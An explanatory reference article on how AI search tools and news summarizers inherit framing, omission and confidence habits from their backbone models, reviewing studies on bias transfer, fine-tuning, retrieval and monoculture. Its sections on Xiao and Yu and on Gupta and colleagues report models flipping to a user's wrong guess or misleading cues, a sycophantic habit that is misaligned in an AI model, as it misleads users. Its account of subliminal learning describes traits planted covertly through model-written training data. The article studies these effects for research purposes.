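# How applications inherit framing, omission and misplaced confidence from the AI models they are built on

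## What does an application take over from the model it is built on?

Most AI search tools, news summarizers and recommenders run on a large language model that another company trained. A large language model is a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict how text continues, which lets it answer questions, summarize and rewrite. The general-purpose model underneath an application is called its backbone. The company that trains and supplies the backbone is the provider, and whoever makes the application is the builder. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as "versatile backbones" that builders adapt to many tasks. A builder who rents one gets its abilities without paying to train them. The application may also take on the model's tendencies in which facts it puts first, which it leaves out and how sure it sounds.

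One example is the news summarizer in NewsBlur, a subscription news reader. Its *Daily Briefing* (2026) scores the stories in a person's feeds with NewsBlur's own formula, which weighs recency, how long other people spend reading a story, how often this reader opens the feed, and the topics the reader has marked as interesting. NewsBlur then sends the stories to an outside provider the reader has picked, whose language model writes the summary. The briefing uses the same menu of models as an older feature for asking questions about a story. In January 2026 the menu listed Claude Opus 4.5, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, and NewsBlur's *ask ai* (2026) advised readers to try another model if a reply felt off, since "they each have their own style".

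An application takes over more than style from its model. If one model's briefing on a new law opens with what the law will cost and another's opens with whom it will help, NewsBlur's readers get a different account of the law depending on the model, even though nobody at NewsBlur chose that difference.

### Where the backbone acts

The underlying model can affect an application at five points: writing the search query, ranking the results, choosing what to include, wording the answer and stating confidence. Few applications leave all five to the model. In the NewsBlur briefing, the company's formula ranks the stories and an ordinary keyword search fills any custom sections, so the model doesn't affect which stories reach the top. It does choose which details of each story to keep and how to word them, though how much it contributes depends on the style setting. The "headlines" style prints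 only linked titles and leaves the model almost nothing to do, while the "editorial" style asks for prose on why each story matters, which invites interpretation.

The backbone model has more influence in search tools. Most of them use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application searches for documents and gives them to the model, which then writes the answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method and distinguished between two kinds of memory, a distinction the field still uses. Parametric memory is what the model knows from training, stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The second memory is the searchable collection, in this case 21 million passages from Wikipedia, which the builder can inspect and replace. Answers can draw on both. On one standard set of questions,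 the paper's system was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer, while a system that could only copy from the passages would have scored zero. Parametric memory helped here, but anything else the model absorbed in training can enter its answers in the same way.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual steps in answering a question from retrieved text. The system turns the user's question into one or more search queries, sometimes by splitting it into sub-questions and sometimes by drafting a hypothetical answer and searching for similar text. It then retrieves candidate passages from an index, re-ranks them by likely relevance, and prompts the model for an answer with citations. A language model often does the first step as well as the last, and its influence on the query is not always harmful. *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026) reports that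 commercial RAG systems routinely have a model rewrite the query, and that simple rewriting reduced the search component's measured biases by 54% in aggregate, though the benefit failed under adversarial conditions.

Applications differ in how many of the steps between question and answer they leave to the model they are built on. *Enhancing Financial Report Question-Answering* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-4.1, a model rented from OpenAI, rewrites the question, a separate, more specialized model scores the passages, and GPT-4.1 writes the answer. In the search pipeline of *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), a single language model plans what the user needs to know, filters the candidate documents to a compact set and writes the response. If that model filters out a document, the document cannot appear in the answer, however carefully the builder has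 worded the instructions for writing it.

Those instructions are part of the prompt, the text an application sends to the model with each request. The part that stays the same between requests, called the system prompt, contains the builder's rules. The financial system's rule is to answer only from the supplied passages. Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on a smaller, chosen dataset.

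Two backbones can fail equally often for different reasons, so it matters to a builder which of the five points is at fault. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten models the same search tool and the same small collections of documents about fictional people and events. In one experiment, the user's question came either alone or with a wrong guess ("I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?"). Xiao and Yu recorded how often a document contradicting the guess appeared in the search results, how often the model opened it, and how often the final answer was right. The table shows how many percentage points each rate fell when the wrong guess was present.

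| Backbone | Contrary document appears in results | Model opens it | Final answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 9.5 | 32.5 | 34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 21.5 |
| Opus 5 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 |

Luna's searches followed the user's guess and often missed the contrary evidence. Qwen3-Next usually got the evidence in its search results but didn't open it. MiniMax mostly opened it, but in 45% of those runs it still gave an answer that Xiao and Yu counted as following the guess. Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. The documents were only around 17 words each and the search tool matched keywords, so Luna's searches may have missed the evidence partly because its queries repeated the name in the guess. The effects may differ in size on the open web. But every model had the same tools, documents and questions, so the differences in their results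 come from the backbones.

### Three habits

An epistemic habit (or "habit") is a stable tendency in how a model selects, presents or expresses confidence in information. Three such habits matter most for applications of this kind.

Framing means presenting facts so that one interpretation stands out. Suppose a city council raises the bus fare by 20 cents to pay for night buses. "Bus riders face another fare rise" and "City funds night buses with small fare rise" are both accurate, but they leave a reader with different opinions of the council. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) gives a real example from two summaries of the same article. The human-written summary reported a study's finding that some burgers and sausages on sale in South Africa were made from the meat of donkeys, goats and water buffalo. The model's summary described the country as "hit by a growing scandal".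 Both summaries could pass a check for factual errors.

Omission is systematically leaving out some kinds of content, viewpoints or qualifications. Suppose a summarizer of medical trials reliably reports that patients improved but leaves out that a fifth of them quit because of side effects, so that every statement in the summary is true. Omission often produces framing, because the content that remains stands out more. But the two need different checks, since a reader can detect an omission only by comparing the summary with the source.

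Calibration is how closely the confidence a system expresses matches how often it is right. If an application attaches "90% sure" to a hundred answers and seventy are correct, it is overconfident by twenty percentage points. Some builders ask the model for a number. In their experiments, Xiao and Yu used the system prompt to request a confidence from 0 to 100 with each final answer. More often, the wording conveys the confidence. "The fire began in the kitchen" expresses more confidence than "investigators suspect that the fire began in the kitchen".

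A model has a habit when its outputs lean in one direction over many comparable inputs. One bad summary can't establish this, because the same model given the same article twice may drop a caveat once and keep it the next time. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, found such a habit when they had nine models summarize political news under several instructions, including instructions to write from the left or from the right. The summaries showed a pervasive pull toward centrist framing, though Grok 4 departed from it far more readily than the others. The pull's absolute strength is harder to judge, because a single automatic evaluator scored every summary and any bias it has would affect all the scores.

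### A definition of inheritance

For a builder the practical question is how much of a habit like this reaches the product. The answer needs two measurements on the same scale. Let *h* be the habit score of the bare model, which does the task with no application around it, and let *H* be the score of the finished application. Now run the application on backbone 1 and then on backbone 2, changing nothing else. The pass-through is

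(H₂ − H₁) / (h₂ − h₁),

that is, how far the application's skew moves when the backbone's own skew moves by one unit. With more than two backbones it is the slope of a line through the points. This is a working definition adopted for this reference, though fitting lines to bias has precedent: *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) fits one for each language model, from the bias of the retrieved documents to the bias of the output.

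In the medical summarizer example, with invented numbers, backbone 1 on its own drops the side effects in 20% of summaries and backbone 2 drops them in 40%. If the application drops them in 15% of cases on the first and 34% on the second, the pass-through is 19/20, or 0.95, so the application inherits almost all of the difference between the backbones. Rates of 25% and 26% would give 0.05, because something in the application, perhaps a template with a compulsory line for side effects, has removed most of the difference. Rates of 20% and 50% would give 1.5, which means the application increases the difference.

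The slope measures how much an application inherits from its backbone, not how bad the application is. An application that omits the side effects 60% of the time on either backbone has a pass-through of zero. The omission is still a serious fault, but it comes from the builder's own prompt, data or design, so a new backbone will not fix it. An inherited distortion is a systematic skew that changes when only the backbone changes.

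The definition misses two cases. First, if every available backbone has the same habit to the same degree, swapping them changes nothing, and the habit seems to come from the application. The definition could partly miss the centrist pull that Kennedy and colleagues found across nine models for this reason. Second, an application can show a skew that the bare model does not show at all. In another of Xiao and Yu's experiments, the search tool listed a document supporting a wrong answer either just before or just after one supporting the right answer. Putting the wrong document first raised adoption of the wrong answer by 66 percentage points with MiniMax M2.5 as the backbone and by 7.6 with GLM-5, though GLM-5's figure is lower partly because it declined to choose in most of its search runs. When the same models received all the evidence in full and did no searching, order made almost no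 difference to either, although the two set-ups also differed in other ways. A builder who tested only the bare models would have rated them equal. The formula doesn't work here either, because it divides by a difference close to zero, but swapping the backbone inside the running application reveals the gap. Real runs are noisy, so estimating the slope reliably from them is a separate measurement problem.

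Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024) gave the passing down of flaws an early name in *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*. Their "Catastrophic Inheritance" covers harms that biased or corrupted training data cause in later uses of a model, including security holes and privacy leaks. They write the harm as a function of the original data and training together with the data and method of the later adaptation, so in their scheme, too, the downstream builder affects the result. This report defines inheritance more narrowly, as what changes in an application when one backbone is swapped for another, without tracing flaws back to training data. A builder can test this without access to anyone's training data.

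### Distortion relative to what?

So far "skew" has meant only a lean in one direction, which is a distortion only relative to some standard. For example, a search tool that picks established medical journals over anonymous blogs has a strong source preference, meaning it tends to choose information by who published it even when the content is equal. Many builders would pay extra for that preference, but it would defeat the purpose of a tool for finding out what patients say to one another.

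In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) observe that talk of bias always implies an unstated standard. They cite a review of 189 papers on bias in AI, 82% of which gave no working definition of the word. They conclude that nothing supplies this standard in the general use of language models, so it is better to ask what position a model's text comes from than how far it departs from neutrality. This argument is strong for an open-ended chatbot but much weaker for a summarizer, which can be checked against its source text, or a product search, which can be checked against the buyer's stated requirements. Murray-Rust and colleagues accept that a law or a benchmark can supply an external standard for decision-making systems. An application with a definite job is closer to that case, and its builder is responsible for supplying the standard.

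The builder therefore has to say whether the output should match the emphasis of the original article, the spread of opinion among the retrieved documents, or the ranking an expert would give. These can conflict, and a summary faithful to a slanted article will be slanted. Human writing isn't a neutral baseline either, since many of the human-written summaries that Pastorino and Moosavi used for comparison also counted as framed, especially those on politics.

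### Many applications, one backbone

One slanted summarizer is a modest problem because a reader can consult another, but the second opinion is less useful if both products run on the same model. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that when many decision-makers use the same algorithm, their shared reliance on it can do harm even if the algorithm is better than what it replaced.

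Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that, in random order, each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second must take the algorithm's second choice. With separate evaluators, the second firm can often hire its own evaluator's first choice, and when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, either one's first choice is better on average than its second. A small gain in accuracy does not make up for losing this benefit of independent rankings. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under two mild conditions on how rankings err, there is always some level of accuracy above the human one at which each firm does better by adopting the algorithm whatever its rival does, but the two together hire worse people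 than if both had kept their evaluators. This loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough.

Estimates of how large such losses get are in dispute. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a tight bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves the question open for other models of monoculture. News readers, unlike employers, are not competing for a single candidate, but they can still benefit from independent errors, provided that different backbones do err differently.

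Overall welfare can also look good while the same people lose every time. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenization. They measure it by dividing the rate at which all the systems fail the same person by the rate expected if their failures were independent. If two résumé screeners each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly reject the same applicant 1% of the time. If the joint rate is 5% instead, the ratio is 5, even though each screener's error rate is still 10%.

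Bommasani and colleagues expected systems that share components to score higher on this ratio. Systems with shared training data generally did, but the results for shared backbones were mixed. In tests on images, models trained from scratch on the same narrow dataset failed together more than models adapted from a common backbone. The method of adaptation also mattered. Freezing the backbone and training only a small classifier on top gave more homogeneous failures than fine-tuning the whole backbone. In the language tests, a light form of fine-tuning that left 99.92% of the backbone's parameters untouched produced failures about as homogeneous as full fine-tuning, which changed them all. The researchers concluded that the number of shared parameters is probably the wrong thing to count. These were small models sorting pictures and short texts into categories, far from today's backbones writing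 prose, so the mixed results are a reason not to assume that applications inherit a backbone's habits, but they are weak evidence of how often applications do.

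## Does further training remove the backbone's habits?

Builders fine-tune a backbone by training it on many examples of the work the application has to do. On some tasks, this training almost entirely replaces the model's earlier habits, while on others it makes a habit weaker but leaves its pattern unchanged.

Studies disagree partly because they count different things as further training. A provider first pretrains a model on a huge general collection of text, producing a base model. The provider then usually fine-tunes the base model on example requests and answers, a step called instruction tuning, and often trains it further on which of two answers people prefer. Most builders rent a model that has already gone through all of this, and some fine-tune it again on their own data. Builders therefore inherit the habits that the provider's fine-tuning creates as well as those that come from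 pretraining.

### The bias transfer hypothesis

The early tests used classifiers, programs that sort texts into fixed categories. Hate-speech classifiers often flag harmless sentences, such as "I am a Muslim", just because they mention a group. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) tested whether a later classifier could inherit a correction for this bias. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on half of a hate-speech dataset while penalizing it for relying on group names. They then removed the part that outputs the category and fine-tuned the rest on the other half of the data without the penalty.

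Some of the benefit of the first-stage penalty survived fine-tuning. On 25,000 harmless sentences from the New York Times, each mentioning a group, the final classifier raised false alarms about 19% of the time, compared with 25% when the first stage had included no penalty. Applying the penalty during the final fine-tuning instead lowered the rate to 16%. The inherited benefit was small on unseen posts from the original dataset, where the measure of extra false alarms fell from 37.4 to 34.3 with the first-stage penalty and to 18.7 with the penalty applied during fine-tuning.

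In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) named the bias transfer hypothesis, which holds that the social biases a model absorbs in pretraining, such as stereotypes, carry over into harmful behaviour on particular tasks after fine-tuning. They tested it on two classifiers built on RoBERTa. One predicted which of 28 occupations a person held, using more than 400,000 online biographies, and the other judged whether comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages were toxic. Before fine-tuning, they applied a debiasing algorithm to RoBERTa's word representations in some runs and added random noise in others. In a third set of runs, they replaced all the pretrained weights with random ones, so that the classifier had no backbone to inherit from.

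However strongly Steed and colleagues debiased RoBERTa, the occupation classifier's bias hardly changed. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon whose biography had used he/him pronouns as one whose biography had used she/her, even though the pronouns had been deleted. A classifier that started from random weights instead of the pretrained model had nearly the same biases, occupation by occupation, with a correlation of 0.93, which suggests that almost none of this bias came from the backbone. For the toxicity classifier, the correlation was 0.64.

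The bias came mostly from the fine-tuning data. In a regression, Steed and colleagues found that a 10% rise in the share of she/her biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the rate of correct labels for she/her biographies relative to he/him ones. Reducing RoBERTa's own bias by as much as debiasing had reduced it for "nurse" was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that relative rate. The biases before and after fine-tuning correlated at 0.43 for occupations, but mainly because the same stereotypes appear in both the pretraining text and the biographies.

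Evening out the pronouns in each occupation made almost no difference to such a classifier, even though the fine-tuning data explained most of its bias. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, found a reason when they repeated both tasks with BERT, a similar model with 110 million parameters. The fine-tuning data again explained most of the bias, and rebalancing again failed. They then deleted from the biographies the 75 words whose representations in BERT were closest to "he" and "she", and bias fell for every occupation. The paper's title overstates the result, though, because deleting the names of groups from the toxicity data helped only when the classifier had no pretraining.

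Most of these early studies measured bias in the backbone with one test and bias in the classifier with another, so a weak correlation between the two could mean either that little bias carried over or that the tests measured different things. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) used one score for both. They counted how much more often a model links an occupation to a male pronoun than to a female one, first when it continues a text and then when a prompt gives it a multiple-choice question. In four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or more across 40 occupations. According to *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024), the correlation stays strong even when the prompt first tells the model to be fair.

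Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so continuity here is less surprising than it would be after fine-tuning. But Sivakumar and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and for Mistral and Falcon that correlation exceeded 0.98, although tuning had partly reduced the size of the biases. The correlation can stay high when biases shrink because it doesn't measure their size. In the largest Llama model, the average bias fell from 22% in plain continuation to 10% in answers to prompts, while the occupations that leaned male or female stayed much the same. A builder would need both measures to see that the bias had shrunk but its pattern had largely persisted.

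### Swapping the instruction data

None of those experiments separates the effects of the backbone and instruction tuning, because a provider's model normally comes with both. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated them with a method they call cross-tuning. They took two base models whose developers had published their training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's instruction dataset was Tulu-2, a curated set of conversations, and T5's was Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. They trained each base model on each dataset separately and repeated all four combinations with three random seeds, because chance differences in training can change a model's behaviour.

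They then tested every model for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. Each test compares answers to a neutral question with answers to a version that adds something irrelevant. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked what share of a budget to allocate, and in the other version they first asked whether the share should be more than 74%. The difference between the average answers gives a score from −1 to 1, where zero means no systematic effect. Each model's 32 scores form a list, or vector.

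Vectors should be similar among models trained on the same instruction dataset if that data creates the biases, and among models built on the same base if the biases come from pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues grouped the vectors both ways and measured how well each grouping fitted. One of their measures, the silhouette score, is close to 1 when every model lies much closer to its own group than to the other, and near 0 when the groups overlap. The table compares the two groupings with random groups and with the groups that K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, found without labels. The last column shows the results when each of the 200 scenarios that make up most of the tests is scored separately.

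| Models grouped by | Silhouette, one score per bias | Silhouette, one score per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Instruction dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| K-means | 0.104 | 0.052 |

The base model explains more than the dataset on both counts, but all the scores are low, so the groups overlap considerably. The average distance was 1.18 between models with the same base and 1.33 between models with different bases. It was 1.24 between models with the same instruction data and 1.28 between models with different instruction data. The dataset also had a detectable effect in the scenario-level analysis. These results support ranking the base model's influence above the dataset's, but not concluding that instruction tuning has no effect.

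The experiment also favoured the base model in some ways. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights W₀ and learns a small correction to add to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

LoRA adds a correction to the model's weights, built from two thin matrices, B and A. The factor α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how complicated it can be. Because LoRA restricts how far a model can move from its starting point, it may well preserve more of that starting point than full fine-tuning would. The researchers also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. When they compared their versions with the developers' own fine-tuned models, the bias scores correlated at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Two base models are also very few, especially since these two differ in architecture as well as pretraining data. The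 best answer to the worry about LoRA is a replication in which Llama 2 and Mistral models, fully fine-tuned by other people on two shared datasets, also grouped by base model.

### Habits that appear only after tuning

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (July 2026). They tested misleading cues in multiple-choice questions. One cue was a user's remark that a wrong answer is probably right, much like the wrong guesses in Xiao and Yu's search experiment. Others included an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers, and a fake earlier reply in which the model had already chosen wrongly. The researchers ran the same prompts through the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models, and counted a flip whenever a model answered correctly without the cue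 but chose the cue's answer with it.

| Model family | Flips, base model | Flips, tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

Apart from Qwen, the base models almost never followed the cues. Raw counts can be misleading, because a model that knows fewer answers has fewer chances to flip. For OLMo 2, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, Gupta and colleagues also report flips as a share of the questions the model could answer. That rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers.

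The habit was also mostly missing from the base models' internal activity. Gupta and colleagues recorded that activity and tested whether it predicted which questions the tuned version would flip on. In the four families other than Qwen, adding the cue improved the prediction little over using the question alone. Only the user's suggestion of an answer left a clear trace before tuning.

The models in this study had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first, and a small pilot by the same researchers suggests that the internal pattern differs when models do reason first. Gupta and colleagues also leave open a broader explanation, that following a bad cue may be a side effect of instruction tuning, which teaches a model to use whatever is in its prompt.

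The conflict with the cross-tuning results is smaller than it looks, because Gupta and colleagues compare one model before and after tuning, whereas Itzhak and colleagues compare tuned models with one another. Both can be right if tuning brings out a habit and the base model helps determine which one. Itzhak and colleagues' scores fit this reading. On one form of belief bias, in which the plausibility of a conclusion sways the judgement of an argument's logic, both base models scored close to zero, at 0.04 and −0.03. Testing them alone would have revealed almost nothing of the differences that appeared after tuning. Once each had been tuned on its own instruction data, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the datasets were swapped, most of the OLMo models stayed negative and most of the T5 models stayed positive.

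Qwen remains the exception, since its base model followed cues more often than its tuned version did. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may be because Qwen's developers had used earlier, instruction-tuned Qwen models to filter the pretraining text and write some of it, but the study's data can't confirm this.

### Habits carried in model-written data

Text written by one model is now often used to train another. A builder might fine-tune a small model on thousands of sample answers from a larger one. If those answers openly display the large model's habits, the small one can pick them up as it would from any other examples. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can also pass through data that contain no reference to it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

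*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which experimenters use a system prompt to tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats. The teacher then continues sequences of three-digit numbers, and the experimenters delete outputs that contain anything besides numbers and separators. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining outputs, without the prompt about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

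The effect depends partly on how the student is trained. Nief and colleagues found that with LoRA, transfer was strongest at a middling rank, about 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and weak at ranks much lower or higher. It disappeared with full fine-tuning. They could test only open models, but the effect also appears reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 when customers fine-tune them through OpenAI's own service. OpenAI doesn't disclose which method the service uses, so a builder who fine-tunes a rented model this way can't tell whether it gets full fine-tuning.

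The system prompt can also affect how often a habit appears. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student trained under Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when that prompt was present and 12.9% when it was absent. The untrained model mentioned them in 8.9%.

Finally, a trait usually passes only between closely related teacher and student models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that this is because the trait travels as a single direction in the model's internal activity, and different models represent the same concept along different directions. It found the same mechanism when the teacher wrote code or paraphrases instead of numbers. The requirement may be looser for ordinary prose. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, cite later work that passed traits between different architectures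 through natural language. Closely related teachers and students are common anyway, because developers sometimes fine-tune a base model on text from its own instruction-tuned version.

Vo and colleagues repeated this process for ten generations. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on 90 examples that name the owl in answers to open-ended questions, then had it write number sequences and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Each newly trained model wrote the numbers used to train the next fresh copy. The first model mentioned owls in every test answer. Averaged over three such chains, the rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% by the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The researchers had picked two of the three chains because their first models produced plenty of usable numbers, so the rates can't be assumed to be typical.

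When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls. Their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the direction associated with the trait. Adding that difference to the original model made it mention owls in 19% of answers, even without the system prompt. So the trait was still there but didn't show without the prompt. A builder who tests a fine-tuned model without the application's system prompt could therefore miss a habit that users will see, or find a habit that doesn't appear in the application.

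Repeated training of this kind rarely strengthens a trait. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran similar chains with text that openly expressed the trait. The seven traits included sycophancy, superstitious optimism and pessimism about Nvidia's shares. When each generation began from a fresh copy of the initial model, traits mostly held steady or faded. In the experiments with free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs showed a clear increase, and growth usually came with a loss of coherence. For example, one model reached almost the maximum score for belief in luck by replying mostly in lucky emojis.

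Roe and colleagues found one reliable way to strengthen a trait, which was to keep training the same model, without restarting, to prefer its own latest answers over the initial model's. A provider that keeps updating a model on its users' preferences could similarly strengthen a trait the model already has if users favour it, though the experiment only simulated those preferences.

Habits learned from model-written data make the result of a backbone swap harder to interpret. If the sample answers express a habit openly, fine-tuning a different backbone on them would probably reproduce it, and the habit would look like the builder's own. A subliminal trait would probably vanish with the swap, because the new backbone would not be related to the model that wrote the data.

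### Where the old habit has room

Steed and colleagues warned that their findings might not extend beyond classification, and the difference between classifying and writing may explain why the evidence conflicts. A classifier's training labels specify the correct answer, so the backbone's habits may have little room to affect the output. When a model writes freely, many sentences are acceptable, and those habits can influence which one it produces.

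The best evidence for this idea comes from *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took short Wikipedia biographies and replaced each person's name with one associated with another country, leaving the stated nationality unchanged. They then ran the altered biographies through fine-tuned summarizers. When a French athlete was renamed Naoki Tsukahara, the summary gave his birthplace as Tokyo. A summarizer built on Facebook's BART model made errors of this kind in 27% of summaries with Asian names and 3% of those with American names.

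Ladhak and colleagues traced the errors to the backbone by having the pretrained model, before any fine-tuning on summaries, complete sentences of the form "[Name] is a citizen of". The more reliably it linked a country's names to that country, the more often the finished summarizer invented that nationality, with a correlation of about 0.8 across countries. A second summarizer, built on PEGASUS, made the error in under 5% of summaries with Asian names. It copied much longer stretches of the article, which left fewer opportunities to invent details. But PEGASUS also linked names to countries more weakly to begin with, so copying may not fully explain the lower error rate.

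Comparing versions of BART avoids that problem. When Ladhak and colleagues fine-tuned it on two other collections of news summaries, it made fewer errors. When they trained only a small added module instead of the whole model, the overall error rate fell from 12.9% to 6.7%. In each case, the errors still mainly affected the same nationalities. Sivakumar and colleagues found something similar with prompts, where a bias shrank but kept the same pattern.

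Other evidence doesn't fit a simple division between classifying and writing. Feng, Park and Tsvetkov (2023) traced political leanings from pretraining text through language models into classifiers that detect hate speech and misinformation. The partial fix that Jin and colleagues built into RoBERTa also carried over to a classifier. Sivakumar and colleagues found strong continuity in multiple-choice answers, where the model can't choose its wording, although the builder also supplies no training labels in that setting.

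Whether fine-tuning removes a habit seems to depend more on what the examples cover than on the form of the output. Steed and colleagues' biographies came with the correct occupation for every person, so the classifier learned exactly the judgement that the researchers later measured. Neither Tulu-2 nor Flan is designed to teach a model how to respond to an irrelevant anchor, and the base model had a stronger influence on models fine-tuned on those datasets.

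One of Steed and colleagues' own experiments, on a classifier, points the same way. They removed every mention of the identity terms, such as "gay", from the toxicity data, so that fine-tuning could not teach the model anything about those words. The pretrained classifier kept almost the same biases as before, with a correlation of 0.93, while the correlation for the classifier without pretraining fell to 0.09 as it lost its biases. Without new data about the words, the pretrained classifier relied on what the backbone had learned about them.

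On this account, a company that fine-tunes a model to sort customer complaints should expect the model to sort them according to the company's labels. If the same model also writes replies, but the training examples contain none, how confident those replies sound will depend largely on the backbone. The account also fits the lower framing rates found after fine-tuning on news summaries, where the examples show how to word a story, and it offers some hope to builders who retrain a model specifically to remove a habit. But it is an interpretation of separate experiments that differ in model, task and measure. A direct test would fine-tune one backbone on the same examples twice, once to output a label and once to write its answer out, and then vary how much the examples reveal about the habit.

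## Do retrieved documents override the model's own leaning?

Unlike fine-tuning, RAG doesn't change the backbone's weights, so what the model learned in training remains and may conflict with the retrieved text. On straightforward factual questions, the model usually follows a clear and relevant document. When several answers are defensible and the model leans towards one, documents can shift its output substantially, but how far depends on the backbone, the topic and the wording of the prompt.

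### When a document contradicts the model's memory

Researchers use the term "knowledge conflict" for a clash between a model's parametric memory and the text it is given. In a test Yu and colleagues used in 2023, the prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. A model that answers "Warsaw" is relying on memory, and one that answers "London" is relying on the text.

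*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several early experiments on conflicts between documents and a model's memory, which gave very different results. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced names in passages with other names, and models still gave their memorized answers 47% of the time. In 2022, Chen and colleagues gave models 50 to 100 passages per question, and models gave the memorized answer in fewer than 3.6% of cases. In 2024, Xie and colleagues supplied fluent passages that contradicted the models' memory, and models followed the text 96% of the time. The quality and quantity of the evidence explain much of the difference. Recent models can still follow a document when they shouldn't. On tasks that called for its own knowledge, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained highly plausible text that contradicted that knowledge.

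Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the capitals test on 31 models of up to 32 billion parameters and added five other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book. Larger models relied more on memory, partly because they had memorized more facts. Several of the smaller models could not name the author of any book in the set, so they had no memorized answer that could conflict with the text. Training after pretraining also affected how often models relied on memory, but the direction differed between model families. The instruction-tuned Ministral 3 models chose the memorized answer 21 percentage points more often than their base versions, while the tuned Qwen3 models chose it 13 points less often.

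The prompt mattered at least as much as the model. All 31 models were more likely to follow a false statement when a fluent paragraph supported it, and rewording the question alone changed how often Qwen3-14B relied on memory by as much as 95 points. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and text is not a stable property of a model. A builder therefore can't look up how much a model relies on documents and has to test it with the application's own prompt.

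*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text influences models least on facts that change over time or that people dispute. Most political questions are disputed. The paper also reports that the kind of fact predicts a model's resistance to the text better than how well known the fact is.

Retrieved documents can make a model's answers better or worse. In *TrustMargin*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer two sets of hard questions, first from memory and then with 20 Wikipedia passages. They scored each answer by its word overlap with the correct one. The passages raised the score from 31.0 to 34.3 on one set and lowered it from 43.5 to 38.3 on the other. A rule that chose between the two finished answers averaged 42.6 across the sets, compared with 37.3 for memory and 36.3 for retrieval.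 The rule considers how plausible the model finds each answer without the passages, and how much more likely each answer becomes when the model sees the question with the passages rather than the passages alone.

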